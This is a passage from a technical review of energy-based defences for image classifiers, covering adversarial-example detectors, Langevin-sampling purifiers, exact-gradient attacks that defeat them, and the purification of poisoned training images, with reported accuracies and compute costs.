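where λ sets how strongly the attack pushes the energy up. They used λ = 1.2. On Imagenette the energies of attacked and normal images then largely overlapped, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero, only slightly more slowly than under ordinary PGD. Beadini and Masi concluded that the overlap made the detector "worthless".

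The formula for the loss shows why this was so easy. Since L is E(x, y) − E(x), the attack maximises

E(x, y) + (λ − 1)E(x)

With λ = 1, the second term disappears, so the attack is no longer pulled towards low energy. It only raises the joint energy, for example by lowering the cat logit of a cat photograph. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) had already tried this and found that it fooled a standard classifier about as well as an ordinary attack, leaving an accuracy of about 0.1% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PGD therefore lowers the energy only as a side effect, and an attack can succeed without doing so. With λ = 1.2, the second term pushes the energy slightly upwards.

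Liu and colleagues' detector has an even simpler weakness against attacks. It accepts images with low energy, and ordinary PGD gives an altered image lower energy than a real photograph. A defender could reject energies on both sides of a normal range, which would catch ordinary PGD and some targeted attacks. But the attacker could then adjust λ until the energy fell inside the range, since the detector checks only one number and the attacker can change thousands of pixel values.

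Combining this detector with adversarial training does not look promising either. Mirza and colleagues examined leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that the more robust a model was, the smaller the difference between the energies of normal and attacked images. The detector relies on this difference, so making a classifier more robust would weaken the signal it uses.

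### Detectors trained against attacks

Other kinds of detectors have failed in the same way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten earlier detectors of various kinds and broke all of them with attacks tailored to each. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were useful only on simple datasets. Some missed attacks even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

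Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid this by training one detector network per class and attacking the detectors during training. The cat detector, for instance, learns to give real cats a high score and everything else a low one. At each update, PGD alters the images of dogs, trucks and so on to raise their cat scores as far as it can within ε, and the detector learns to score these altered images low. The real cats stay unaltered, which is the asymmetry in the title.

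If h(x) is the detector's output, which should be 1 for a real cat and 0 for anything else, training minimises

(average over other classes of the worst loss of h(x + δ) against 0) + (average over cats of the loss of h(x) against 1)

where δ is any change within ε. A real attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, but the attacks in training only have to fool the detector. Dropping the other requirement gives the training attack more freedom, so its worst loss is at least as high as the one a real attacker could cause.

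Training a detector for one class, such as cats, resembles training an EBM. The negative of the detector's raw score serves as the image's energy for that class. Training lowers the energy of real cat images and raises the energy of images that PGD has pushed towards low energy, so PGD takes the place of the Langevin chains used in ordinary EBM training. Unlike a standard classifier, the detector therefore learns from the abnormal images that an attacker might use.

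Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In their integrated version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class and only the detector for that class checks the image, which takes two forward passes. The generative version runs all the detectors without a separate classifier, picks the class with the lowest energy and rejects the image if that energy is too high. On CIFAR-10 this takes ten forward passes, which can run in parallel. Yin and colleagues called the heavy computation a major drawback of their methods, since each class needs its own network.

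They also tested the integrated version against an attacker who knew about it. Their first combined attack often got stuck on images that the detector could still catch. A simpler attack worked better. It targets the classifier while the classifier's answer is correct, and the detectors when that answer is wrong.

To measure a detector without fixing a cut-off, they used the AUC, the probability that a random normal image gets a higher score than a random attacked one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the detectors for the first two classes had AUCs of 0.922 and 0.953 against 20 steps of PGD. With 500 smaller steps, the AUCs were almost the same, at 0.920 and 0.950, which suggests that the training had worked against this kind of attack. But if the scores of normal and attacked images formed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch only about 63% of attacks at a cut-off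 that rejected 5% of normal images.

With the cut-off set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, getting every attack past the energy-based detector took changes with an average Euclidean length of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector. The changes also tended to show visible features of the class the attacker was aiming for, so the energies had captured something about how the classes look. As a classifier, however, the generative version made about as many errors under attack as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which needs only one forward pass and rejects no inputs.

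Even these gains relied on the attacks that Yin and colleagues had chosen. Their detector was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020.

Another of the thirteen defences combined a classifier with a separate detector, and the attack on it applies to energy scores too. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked only the classifier, and the detector caught just 10% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images. Lowering the detector's score directly took a lot of computation and failed. They then chose a clean image from another class and altered the attacked image until its internal features matched the clean one's. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time on CIFAR-10. Any score computed from those features then matches the clean image's score, so a cat photograph given the internal features of a real truck photograph also has the truck's logits and energy.

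A separately trained EBM like that of Hill and colleagues would not share those features, so the attacker would have to include its energy in the attack as well. This would take little extra compute. Scoring an image takes a single forward pass, with no chain and no noise, which makes the detector fast but also gives the attacker a clean gradient. Each PGD step would need one extra energy gradient, so a 50-step attack would need 50, compared with more than a million through Hill and colleagues' purifier.

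## Purifying images with 1,500 Langevin steps

A detector can only refuse a suspicious image, whereas a purifier still returns a label. Hill and colleagues claimed that theirs was the first purifier to protect an ordinary classifier, one trained only on unaltered images, about as well as adversarial training would. It runs 1,500 Langevin steps on each image. Under an adaptive attack at ε = 8/255, it kept 54.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Six years later, Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a closely related version with exact gradients and found a robust accuracy of 6.1%. (Hill worked on both papers. Yuan Du is not the Du who built IGEBM.)

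### Two earlier purifiers

PixelDefend updated an image's pixels to make the image more probable under a generative model, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 9%. Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018) came closer to the later system in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*. Their method, MALADE, purifies an image with Langevin steps.

MALADE estimates the score without an energy network. It uses a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to recover a clean image from a noisy copy. The autoencoder's correction points towards more probable images. On the toy bell curve with variance 1, the best denoiser for noise of standard deviation 0.1 moves x = 3 to about 2.970. Dividing the correction of −0.0297 by the noise variance, 0.01, gives −2.97, which is close to the true score of −3.

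Srinivasan and colleagues worried that sampling could move an image into a neighbouring class. In one of their examples, an attack made a classifier read a handwritten 6 as an 8. Plain Langevin sampling removed the traces of the 8 but turned the digit into a 5. They therefore trained the denoiser with class information, and with the new denoiser the digit stayed a 6.

They also argued that MALADE scatters its results so widely that no white-box attacker could steer an image to a chosen weak spot, but their survey of attacks describes EOT as effective against any randomised defence. Hill and colleagues list MALADE with a robust accuracy of 0.48% on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Scattering the results does not help if the classifier misclassifies most of the points where a chain can end.

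### Training an energy for long chains

A chain of 1,500 steps is only useful if the classifier can still label the final image. JEM and IGEBM failed here because their long chains drifted towards oversaturated images. Hill and colleagues fixed the drift by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns a loss gradient into a weight update, partway through training. They started with Adam and finished with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate.

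SGD multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate. Adam also divides the result by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized update. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves a weight by 0.0000001 and Adam moves it by about 0.0001, a thousand times as far.

Adam is fast early in training but probably harmful at the end. The loss gradient of an EBM shrinks as the model's samples come to resemble the data. SGD's updates shrink with it, while Adam keeps changing the energy. The stored samples may look realistic only because the energy keeps changing. Once training stops and the energy is fixed, a long chain can move into regions that training never corrected.

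To test how much the switch mattered, Hill and colleagues trained a second EBM with Adam throughout and kept everything else the same. Its long chains produced oversaturated images, so its natural accuracy was too low for a useful defence. An image that the system mislabels without an attack also counts as a failure under attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy.

This training uses nothing from the classifier, so a defender can put the same EBM in front of different classifiers for the same kind of image.

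### Removing the attack but keeping the class

Hill and colleagues call a Langevin chain memoryless because its state eventually stops depending on its starting point, and metastable because it leaves a region of low energy only slowly. The defence works only if the chain loses that dependence before it leaves the region.

An energy function might have two valleys, one for cats and one for trucks, with a ridge between them. A chain moves around its own valley fairly quickly, but it leaves only when a run of noise carries it over the ridge, and the typical wait grows exponentially with the ridge's height. If the chain's position within the valley stops depending on its starting point after about 50 steps, and the ridge is 8 units of energy above the valley floor, crossing takes very roughly 50 × e⁸ steps, or 150,000. A chain of 1,500 steps would therefore remove the attack's effect but almost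 never change the image's class.

These two times are closer together for real images. Purification lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 84.1%, so for about one image in nine the sampling destroys information the classifier needs. The EBM's training also doesn't force its valleys to match the classifier's classes, though Hill and colleagues found that they match well enough in practice.

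The added noise does little to clean the image by itself, because it varies at random from pixel to pixel, while the attack pushes every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Ten steps with τ = 0.01 add noise of about 0.01 × √10 = 0.032 per pixel, which is as large as an attack at ε = 8/255. But in a toy classifier that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a plus or minus sign, the attack can shift the total by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, while the noise typically shifts it by √3,072 × 0.032, or about 1.8. Even 1,500 steps of pure noise would typically shift it by only about 21.

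The energy gradient therefore has to remove most of the attack, a little at each step. Hill and colleagues measured how many steps this takes on 1,000 test images, using a slightly weakened adaptive attack. Up to 100 steps, the defence had almost no robustness. Robust accuracy then rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. They chose 1,500 as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computation.

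### Averaging over 150 chains

Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier as an average over all possible chains:

F(x) = average of f(T(x)) over the purifier's noise

where f gives the logits of the purified image T(x). The predicted class is the one with the highest average logit. F has no randomness left, so an image either fools it or does not. The 150 replicates give an estimate of F.

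Some images need this many chains because the correct class is only slightly ahead. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 0.5 on average, but the lead varies between chains with a standard deviation of 2. If the leads are normally distributed, one chain gives the right label 60% of the time. Averaging ten chains raises this to 79%, and averaging 150 raises it to 99.9%. If an attack had lowered the average lead to −0.5, averaging 150 chains would give the wrong label 99.9% of the time, because averaging reduces the effect of variation between chains but does not correct a shift in their mean.

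In their tests, 150 replicates came close to the method's best possible accuracy. Du and colleagues later settled on 50 for CIFAR-10. When they re-ran the original EBM on 510 images, natural accuracy was 70.0% with one chain and 81.1% with 50. A defender who ran a single chain to save computation would therefore lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

### The CIFAR-10 results

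Hill and colleagues first tried the easy attack, PGD on the classifier alone. Under this attack, the classifier's accuracy was zero without purification and 78.9% with 1,500 Langevin steps.

Hill and colleagues' main test combined BPDA and EOT, with 50 steps of size 2/255 and gradients averaged over 15 chains at each step. This followed the advice of Tramèr and colleagues, who recommend averaging gradients within the attack rather than averaging the results of several failed attacks. Hill and colleagues repeated the attack from five random starting points on all 10,000 test images, and robust accuracy fell to 54.9%.

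They compared this with three adversarially trained classifiers. The first was the network of Mądry and colleagues. The second was TRADES, a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues that explicitly balances natural against robust accuracy. The third was a 2019 method by Carmon and colleagues that adds unlabelled images to training. ME-Net, which reconstructs images from randomly masked pixels, was the strongest earlier purifier in the comparison.

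| Defence | Attack | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, 1,500 steps | PGD on the classifier only | 84.1% | 78.9% |
| EBM, 1,500 steps | BPDA and EOT | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | PGD | 84.9% | 56.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | PGD | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| ME-Net | BPDA and EOT | 94% | 15% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 95% | 9% |

On these figures, the EBM was clearly better than the earlier purifiers and roughly level with TRADES, but worse than the best adversarial training. The comparison also favours the EBM, because BPDA only approximates a purifier's gradient, while PGD uses the exact gradient of an adversarially trained network. The weaker attack can make the EBM look more robust than it is.

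Hill and colleagues used the same settings on two other datasets of small images. On SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers, the EBM had 92.2% natural and 67.6% robust accuracy, compared with 89.6% and 50.4% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the EBM had 51.7% natural and 26.1% robust accuracy, compared with 59.6% and 25.5% for adversarial training. The low natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 is expected because sampling makes classes that differ in fine detail easier to confuse. Hill and colleagues say that keeping an image's appearance more stable could help in such cases.

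Against attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the change to an image instead of the change per pixel, the EBM was more robust than the networks of Mądry and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues. Both groups had trained their networks against per-pixel attacks. Hill and colleagues suggest that the EBM does better here because it never trains on any particular attack.

They checked whether a more powerful attacker would do better. With 20 replicates per step and up to 1,000 attack steps, most successful attacks still came within the first 50 steps. A few more came within the first few hundred, some of them probably due to chance in the averaged prediction. Adding replicates stopped helping at about 20 to 30. This suggests that the attack had nearly reached its limit. But every version used the same approximate gradient, so the checks did not test what a better gradient would do.

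### The time for one prediction

The energy network is small, with fewer than 700,000 weights. Running 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images took 13 seconds on an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card from 2019. Each step took 8.7 milliseconds for the whole batch, and each chain used 0.13 seconds of GPU time.

A prediction with 150 replicates takes 225,000 energy gradients and 150 × 0.13 = 19.5 seconds of GPU time. A user with one such card would wait about 20 seconds for the label of one 32 × 32 pixel image.

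Using 50 replicates would reduce the GPU time to about 6.5 seconds. A single chain would take 0.13 seconds of GPU time in a full batch, but a user with only one image would not fill a batch and would probably wait longer.

The same speed explains why the robustness test takes days. With 15 replicates at each of 50 attack steps, the test requires 750 chains per image, or 7.5 million for 10,000 images. At 0.13 seconds per chain, that is 975,000 seconds of GPU time, which is 11.3 days on one GPU or 2.8 days on four. Hill and colleagues reported about 2.5 days on four GPUs.

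The estimate doesn't include the time saved by skipping images that the system already mislabels, or the time spent running 150 chains per image to identify them. These omissions partly cancel. Five restarts at 2.5 days each would take 12.5 days.

Sampling from IGEBM and JEM was 20 to 30 times slower because their networks are larger. At that speed, one chain takes 2.6 to 3.9 seconds, and a prediction with 150 replicates takes 6.5 to 10 minutes of GPU time. One run of the adaptive attack over the full test set would take 50 to 75 days on the same four cards. Speed therefore depends as much on the size of the energy network as on the number of steps, and Hill and colleagues could run 1,500 steps because their smaller network made each step fast.

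Training takes much longer than a prediction but happens only once. At 8.7 milliseconds per step for a batch of 100 images, the 15 million sampling steps in training would take about 36 hours, not counting the weight updates.

### The argument from chaos

Hill and colleagues gave another reason to expect robustness, taken from the study of chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points end up far apart. To measure this for Langevin sampling, one can run two chains from nearly the same image, give both exactly the same noise and track the distance d between them. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth of log d per step:

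λ = lim (1/k) log(d_k / d_0) as k grows

where d_k is the distance after k steps. If the distance grows by 0.1% per step, λ is about 0.001, and the chains are 4.5 times as far apart after 1,500 steps as at the start. A positive exponent means chaos, and a negative one means that nearby chains come together.

They varied the strength of the noise and measured the exponent at each level. Weak noise produced orderly chains and oversaturated images, while strong noise produced chaotic chains and grainy images. The normal noise level was just on the chaotic side of the transition, in the narrow range where long chains produce realistic images. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to find informative gradients, because sampling unpredictably magnifies each small change he makes.

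But if chaos only makes the gradient erratic, this is another case of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues warned about, and the attacker just needs a better way to look for adversarial images.

The attacker also does not have to predict where any one chain goes, because the defence averages over many. Suppose that, for a cat photograph, the classifier labels the final images of 60% of the chains as cats and the other 40% as dogs. If it is equally confident in both cases, the attacker only has to bring the share of cats below half.

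In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on randomness. They dispute the common belief that random transformations at prediction time make adversarial inputs harder to find, and they call such defences flawed.

Chaos might still help the defender if it mixed the chains so thoroughly that the attacker's change no longer affected the average. The exponent cannot establish this because it measures how fast two neighbouring chains with the same noise separate, while the defence depends on how much the distribution of end points shifts. Testing this requires attacking the average with the best available gradient.

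### Attacking through the whole chain

Hill and colleagues did not test exact gradients through all 1,500 steps because of memory limits. Ordinary software stores every intermediate result of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. When Du and colleagues tried to compute exact gradients for one image, memory use rose with each step, and a 16-gigabyte card could hold at most about 150 steps.

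They solved the problem with gradient checkpointing. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step and moves them off the graphics card. On the backward pass, the attacker reloads one saved image, recomputes one step, computes the gradient through it and passes the result to the previous step. The 1,500 saved images take about 18 megabytes per chain at four bytes per number, and the noise takes the same amount. Memory use on the card stays constant, and the computation takes about twice as long.

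The gradient through one Langevin step shows what BPDA leaves out:

∂x'/∂x = I − (τ²/2) ∇²E(x)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is, and ∇²E is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the energy curves. The gradient through the whole chain is the product of 1,500 factors of this form. BPDA replaces that product with I.

Each factor is very close to I, because τ²/2 is only 0.00005, but the small differences compound. Suppose the energy has curvature 20 in one direction throughout the chain. Each step then shrinks a change in that direction by 0.1%, and after 1,500 steps only 22% of it is left. In a direction with curvature −20, the same change grows to 4.5 times its size. BPDA treats both directions alike, whereas an attacker with the exact gradient can choose changes that the purifier would amplify over ones it would shrink.

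The original EBM hides this information because it uses LeakyReLU, a function applied inside the network that has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0.05 for negative ones. This makes the energy a set of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Inside each piece the second derivatives are zero, so every factor in the product is exactly I, and the exact gradient is the same as the BPDA gradient.

The sampling is still sensitive to small changes. Two neighbouring images in the same piece take identical steps if they receive the same noise, but they can separate once an edge falls between them. Hill and colleagues measured this separation as chaos, but the derivative computed by the software does not capture it. This is close to what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient, which is missing or misleading even though the defence still responds to changes in its input.

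Du and colleagues therefore trained a new EBM with the same structure but a smooth version of LeakyReLU, whose slope rises from 0.02 to 1 over a narrow range around zero, so the second derivatives no longer vanish. They attacked it on 510 CIFAR-10 images with 100 PGD steps and 20 replicates per step, once with BPDA and once with exact gradients. They then checked each final image with 50 fresh chains.

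| EBM | Attack at ε = 8/255 | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | BPDA and EOT | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Original, re-run | BPDA and EOT | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Smooth | BPDA and EOT | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Smooth | Exact gradients and EOT | 84.5% | 6.1% |

The last two rows use the same model, images, and number of attack steps and replicates, so the difference of 44 percentage points comes from the gradient. A version of the attack with an automatic step size also left robust accuracy at 6.1%. The smooth EBM is less robust than any of the adversarially trained classifiers in Hill and colleagues' comparison. Under an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, its robust accuracy fell from 73.1% with BPDA to 41.8% with exact gradients, so its apparent strength against such attacks was also partly due to BPDA's weak gradient.

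Averaging over 50 chains instead of using one raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 44.1% to 49.8%, but lowered it under the exact attack from 8.4% to 6.1%. Both effects are expected, because averaging strengthens whichever result most chains give. For about half of the BPDA images, most chains still ended in the right class, so averaging helped the defender. The exact attack sent most chains to the wrong class, so averaging made the wrong answer more reliable.

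The result also undermines the argument that chaotic sampling makes useful gradients impossible, because averaging 20 exact gradients worked. Du and colleagues did not measure the Lyapunov exponent of the smooth EBM, so it may be less chaotic than the original, but its natural accuracy and robustness under BPDA are similar to the original's.

The missing second derivatives explain the difference between the networks better than the second explanation they suggest, which is that LeakyReLU weakens the attack by shrinking gradients. A slope of 0.05 applied over five layers shrinks a gradient to about 0.0000003 of its size, but their smooth function has a slope of only 0.02 for clearly negative numbers, which would shrink the gradient even more.

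Strictly speaking, the original EBM's 54.9% still stands, because the exact attack gives nothing new on a network with LeakyReLU. A defender could keep the sharp edges on purpose, but this would only hide the gradient again, and an attacker could get round it in at least two ways. The first is to run the original EBM on the forward pass and use the smooth function's derivatives on the backward pass, which is BPDA with a much better approximation than the identity. The second is to make adversarial images against the smooth EBM and try them on the original, since both networks learned from the same data. Du and colleagues leave networks with sharp edges to future work.

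## Training for chains of fixed length, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The energy model in the 2020 defence kept its images realistic for 100,000 Langevin steps or more, but purification used only 1,500 steps. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained models to keep images realistic for about 2,000 steps and accepted that they would deteriorate after that. This let them train a purifier for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger and more varied than those in CIFAR-10. Their purifier still needed hundreds or thousands of steps for every prediction. In 2024 another group used similar sampling to clean training images, which adds no delay at prediction but protects against a different attack.

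### The price of a model that is stable for 100,000 steps

The 2020 training started its chains from a bank of stored images and never replaced any of them, so the chains grew longer as training went on. Hill and colleagues found that this works badly for large datasets. A bank of limited size cannot represent the variety in ImageNet, and images that stay in it too long get stuck in one low-energy region and develop defects that persist through many updates.

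Restarting some chains from pure noise makes the samples more varied but can make training unstable. A restarted image has a high energy until it begins to look like a photograph, so each batch mixes half-formed images with realistic ones, and the loss gradient varies a lot from batch to batch.

Hill and colleagues also trained models to be stable for 100,000 steps or more. To combine this with restarts, they kept new images in a separate bank for 50,000 to 75,000 steps before using them to update the weights. They tried this on ImageNet only at 64 × 64 pixels. When they required stability for only about 2,000 steps, they could work at 224 × 224, about 12 times as many pixels.

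### Restarting chains at the right age

The new training method still runs short chains of K = 100 steps from a bank. After each run, it replaces the stored image with a fresh one with probability

p = K / K_def

where K_def is the number of steps the defender wants the model to be stable for. With K_def = 2,000, p is 100/2,000 = 0.05. A stored image then lasts 20 runs on average, or 2,000 steps.

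The fresh images come from a generator, a network trained beforehand to turn random noise into a realistic picture. Its weights stay fixed while the energy model learns. Hill and colleagues say real photographs would work too, but they chose a generator so that the two networks could also make new pictures from scratch.

The restart probability determines which mistakes training can correct. If chains drift towards garish colours after 1,800 steps, the bank will contain many garish images, and the next updates will raise their energy. But only 36% of stored images survive beyond 2,000 steps, and 0.6% beyond 10,000. A fault that appears after 10,000 steps therefore has almost no effect on the weights. Hill and colleagues could get stable chains of at least 50,000 steps by restarting them less often.

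For CIFAR-10, the paper's main text gives a restart probability of 0.05 and 1,500 steps for purification, but the list of settings at the end gives 0.025 and 2,000 steps.

### Why the learning rate has to fall

A stored image that has gone through 2,000 sampling steps did so in 20 segments, each under a slightly different energy function because the weights changed in between. The segments are equivalent to one long chain only if the energy function hardly changed over that time.

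Hill and colleagues therefore started with a learning rate of 0.0001 and divided it by ten at updates 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000, out of 150,000. Their ImageNet bank held 10,000 images. If each batch had 100 images, a stored image would come up about once every 100 updates, and its 20 runs would span about 2,000 updates. They used the Adam optimiser, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. Over those 2,000 updates, a weight that kept moving in one direction could change by 0.2 at the start of training but only by 0.00002 at the end, when all 20 runs would use practically the same energy function.

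To check this, they trained a CIFAR-10 model in the same way but never lowered the learning rate. Its images lost their realism within 1,500 steps, despite the restarts.

This also helps explain a result from the 2020 paper, in which a model trained with Adam throughout produced oversaturated images and one that switched to plain SGD did not. The 2022 models used Adam throughout but were stable for as long as the defence needed. The 2020 model therefore probably produced oversaturated images because Adam's late updates were too large, which a low enough learning rate can also fix.

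### A small change on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, with 1,500 steps and ε = 8/255, the new purifier had 79% natural and 56.7% robust accuracy, compared with 84.1% and 54.9% for the 2020 version. Hill and colleagues presented the new result as the best for any purifier, but they attacked 5,000 images, so the gain of 1.8 percentage points in robust accuracy is only about twice its standard error. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by five points.

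The two attacks also differed. Both combined BPDA and EOT over 50 steps, but according to the list of settings, the 2022 attack averaged 48 chains at each step, compared with 15 in 2020, which should make it stronger. However, the 2020 test restarted the attack from five random points, while the 2022 procedure describes a single start.

Prediction was hardly any faster. With 128 chains of 1,500 steps, one image needs 192,000 energy gradients, compared with 225,000 before.

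The robust accuracy also depends on the attack using BPDA. Du and colleagues' smooth purifier lost 44 points when the attack used exact gradients instead. The 2022 model might do better, but its training was not designed to resist exact gradients.

### The first energy-based defence on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hill and colleagues placed their purifier in front of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier trained only on unaltered images. They used 200 Langevin steps and attacked 10,000 validation images at ε = 2/255. Natural accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8%.

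The baselines were several adversarially trained classifiers. Free adversarial training reduces computation by reusing gradients from earlier attacks. Fast adversarial training uses a one-step attack from a random starting point. Smooth adversarial training replaces the network's non-smooth activation functions with smooth ones.

| Defence | ε | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
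| EBM, 200 steps | 2/255 | 68.4% | 41.8% |
| EBM, 200 steps, heavier attack | 2/255 | 68.3% | 38% |
| Fast adversarial training | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% |
| Free adversarial training | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Smooth adversarial training | 4/255 | 82.2% | 58.6% |

At the same ε, the EBM was slightly less robust than the two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, and more accurate on unaltered images. Smooth adversarial training did far better on both measures, even though it was tested against an attacker that could change each pixel by twice as much. Its accuracy under attack would be the same or higher at ε = 2/255, so the EBM trails it by at least 17 points. Hill and colleagues acknowledged that their ImageNet results did not yet match the best adversarial training and called the experiment a proof of concept.

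The heavier attack used 200 steps instead of 50 and averaged 32 chains per step instead of 16. This took about 1.3 million energy gradients per image, eight times as many as the standard attack, so Hill and colleagues ran it on only 1,600 images. They described the robust accuracy as consistent with the first result, but the drop of almost four points is about three times its standard error, which suggests that the standard attack had not reached full strength. Both attacks used BPDA, so an exact gradient might lower the accuracy further.

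### Why 200 steps did not make purification cheap

The 7.5-fold drop from 1,500 steps to 200 is partly due to an easier task. At ε = 2/255, the attacker can change each pixel by only a quarter as much as at 8/255, so the purifier has less to remove.

The ImageNet purifier also took larger steps, with τ = 0.02, twice the CIFAR-10 value. Noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 200 steps add about 0.02 × √200 = 0.28 per pixel. Adding the same amount at τ = 0.01 would take 800 steps. By this measure, the ImageNet chain was a little over half as long as the CIFAR-10 chain.

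Each step also takes far more computation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If the energy network used the same computation per pixel, 200 steps would take as much computation as 9,800 steps on CIFAR-10, or 6.5 full chains. The real ratio is probably higher, because the ImageNet energy network is larger, with a design taken from the image generator BigGAN. A graphics card can process many pixels at once, so the time per image would increase less than the computation. Hill and colleagues did not report prediction times.

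They averaged 64 chains for each ImageNet prediction, which comes to 12,800 energy gradients and 64 passes through EfficientNet-B7.

The main gain was that training now worked on a dataset where the earlier method was impractical, though it still took 15 million sampling steps. The control over stability may be hard to get from models trained without sampling. Hill and colleagues could not get a significant defence from a pretrained score model, contrary to the results of Yoon and colleagues.

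### Purifying the training images instead

Sampling before the classifier is trained removes the delay. *PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this to defend against data poisoning. A poisoner plants altered images in the data a classifier will learn from, for example by posting them online where someone will collect them. The changes are usually too small to notice and the labels stay correct, so checking the images by eye does not help.

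The poisoning attacks tested included Gradient Matching and Narcissus. Gradient Matching makes the trained classifier mislabel one chosen test image. It alters 500 training images so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on that test image with the wrong label. Narcissus hides a faint pattern, called a trigger, in training images of one class. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that class, so the attacker can later add it to any picture to get that label.

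PureEBM runs one Langevin chain on every training image, because the defender doesn't know which ones are poisoned, and saves the result. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier on the purified images and uses it as usual. The chain has 150 steps when the classifier is trained from scratch. When the classifier starts from pretrained weights, the chain has 500 steps if only the last layer is retrained and 1,000 if the whole network is.

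The same year, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues extended the method in *PureGen* and compared it with diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a trained network. They also tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives the poison's success rate, then natural accuracy.

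| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% |
| EBM, 150 steps | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% |
| Diffusion, 75 steps | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% |

The EBM removed nearly all of the poison and lowered accuracy by about two points, but JPEG compression did almost as well against Narcissus in a tiny fraction of the time. The EBM's advantage was clearer on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, where Narcissus succeeded 7.7% of the time after EBM purification and 18.9% after JPEG compression. Diffusion reduced the success rate to 4.8% but lowered accuracy by three points more than the EBM did.

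The energy model does not need clean training data. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images that all carried Narcissus triggers, and it still reduced the attack's success rate to 1.4%.

### How many steps poison removal takes

Pooladzandi and colleagues varied the number of steps for a classifier designed to train in ten passes through the data. The times are for an A100 graphics card and include purification and training.

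| Langevin steps | Narcissus success | Natural accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 94.0% | 7 s |
| 25 | 10.6% | 92.8% | 55 s |
| 50 | 2.2% | 92.4% | 93 s |
| 150 | 1.9% | 91.5% | 245 s |
| 300 | 1.7% | 90.6% | 478 s |

Fifty steps removed most of the poison, and further steps mainly reduced accuracy. In the 2020 defence, 100 steps gave almost no robustness against an adaptive attack. The difference is probably due more to the attacker than to the sampling, since the attacker in the poisoning experiments didn't take the purifier into account. The classifier also trains on purified images, so it can adjust to the changes the chain makes, whereas the classifiers in the earlier defences were trained only on ordinary photographs.

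With 150 steps, purification took about 238 seconds for 50,000 images, or about 5 milliseconds per image. The 2020 defence took about 20 seconds per prediction on an older card, mostly because it ran 150 chains of 1,500 steps instead of one chain of 150 steps.

The defender purifies each training image only once, however many predictions follow. On a TPU v3, one of Google's AI processors, Bhat and colleagues took 923 seconds to purify CIFAR-10 with the EBM and 4,181 with diffusion. Training one classifier took 3,690 seconds, so purifying with the EBM added 25%. If ten classifiers used the same purified images, it would add 2.5% to each one's training time. These figures exclude the time to train the EBM, though one EBM can purify several datasets.

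### Limits of purifying before training

Purifying the training images does not protect against adversarial inputs, because the finished classifier is an ordinary one that an attacker can run PGD against directly. Pooladzandi and colleagues claim that classifiers trained on purified images are more robust to small changes. Their evidence is that the loss has lower curvature with respect to the weights, and that maps of the pixels influencing a decision look more sensible. Neither measures accuracy under PGD. Purifying each image again at prediction time would bring back the sampling delay.

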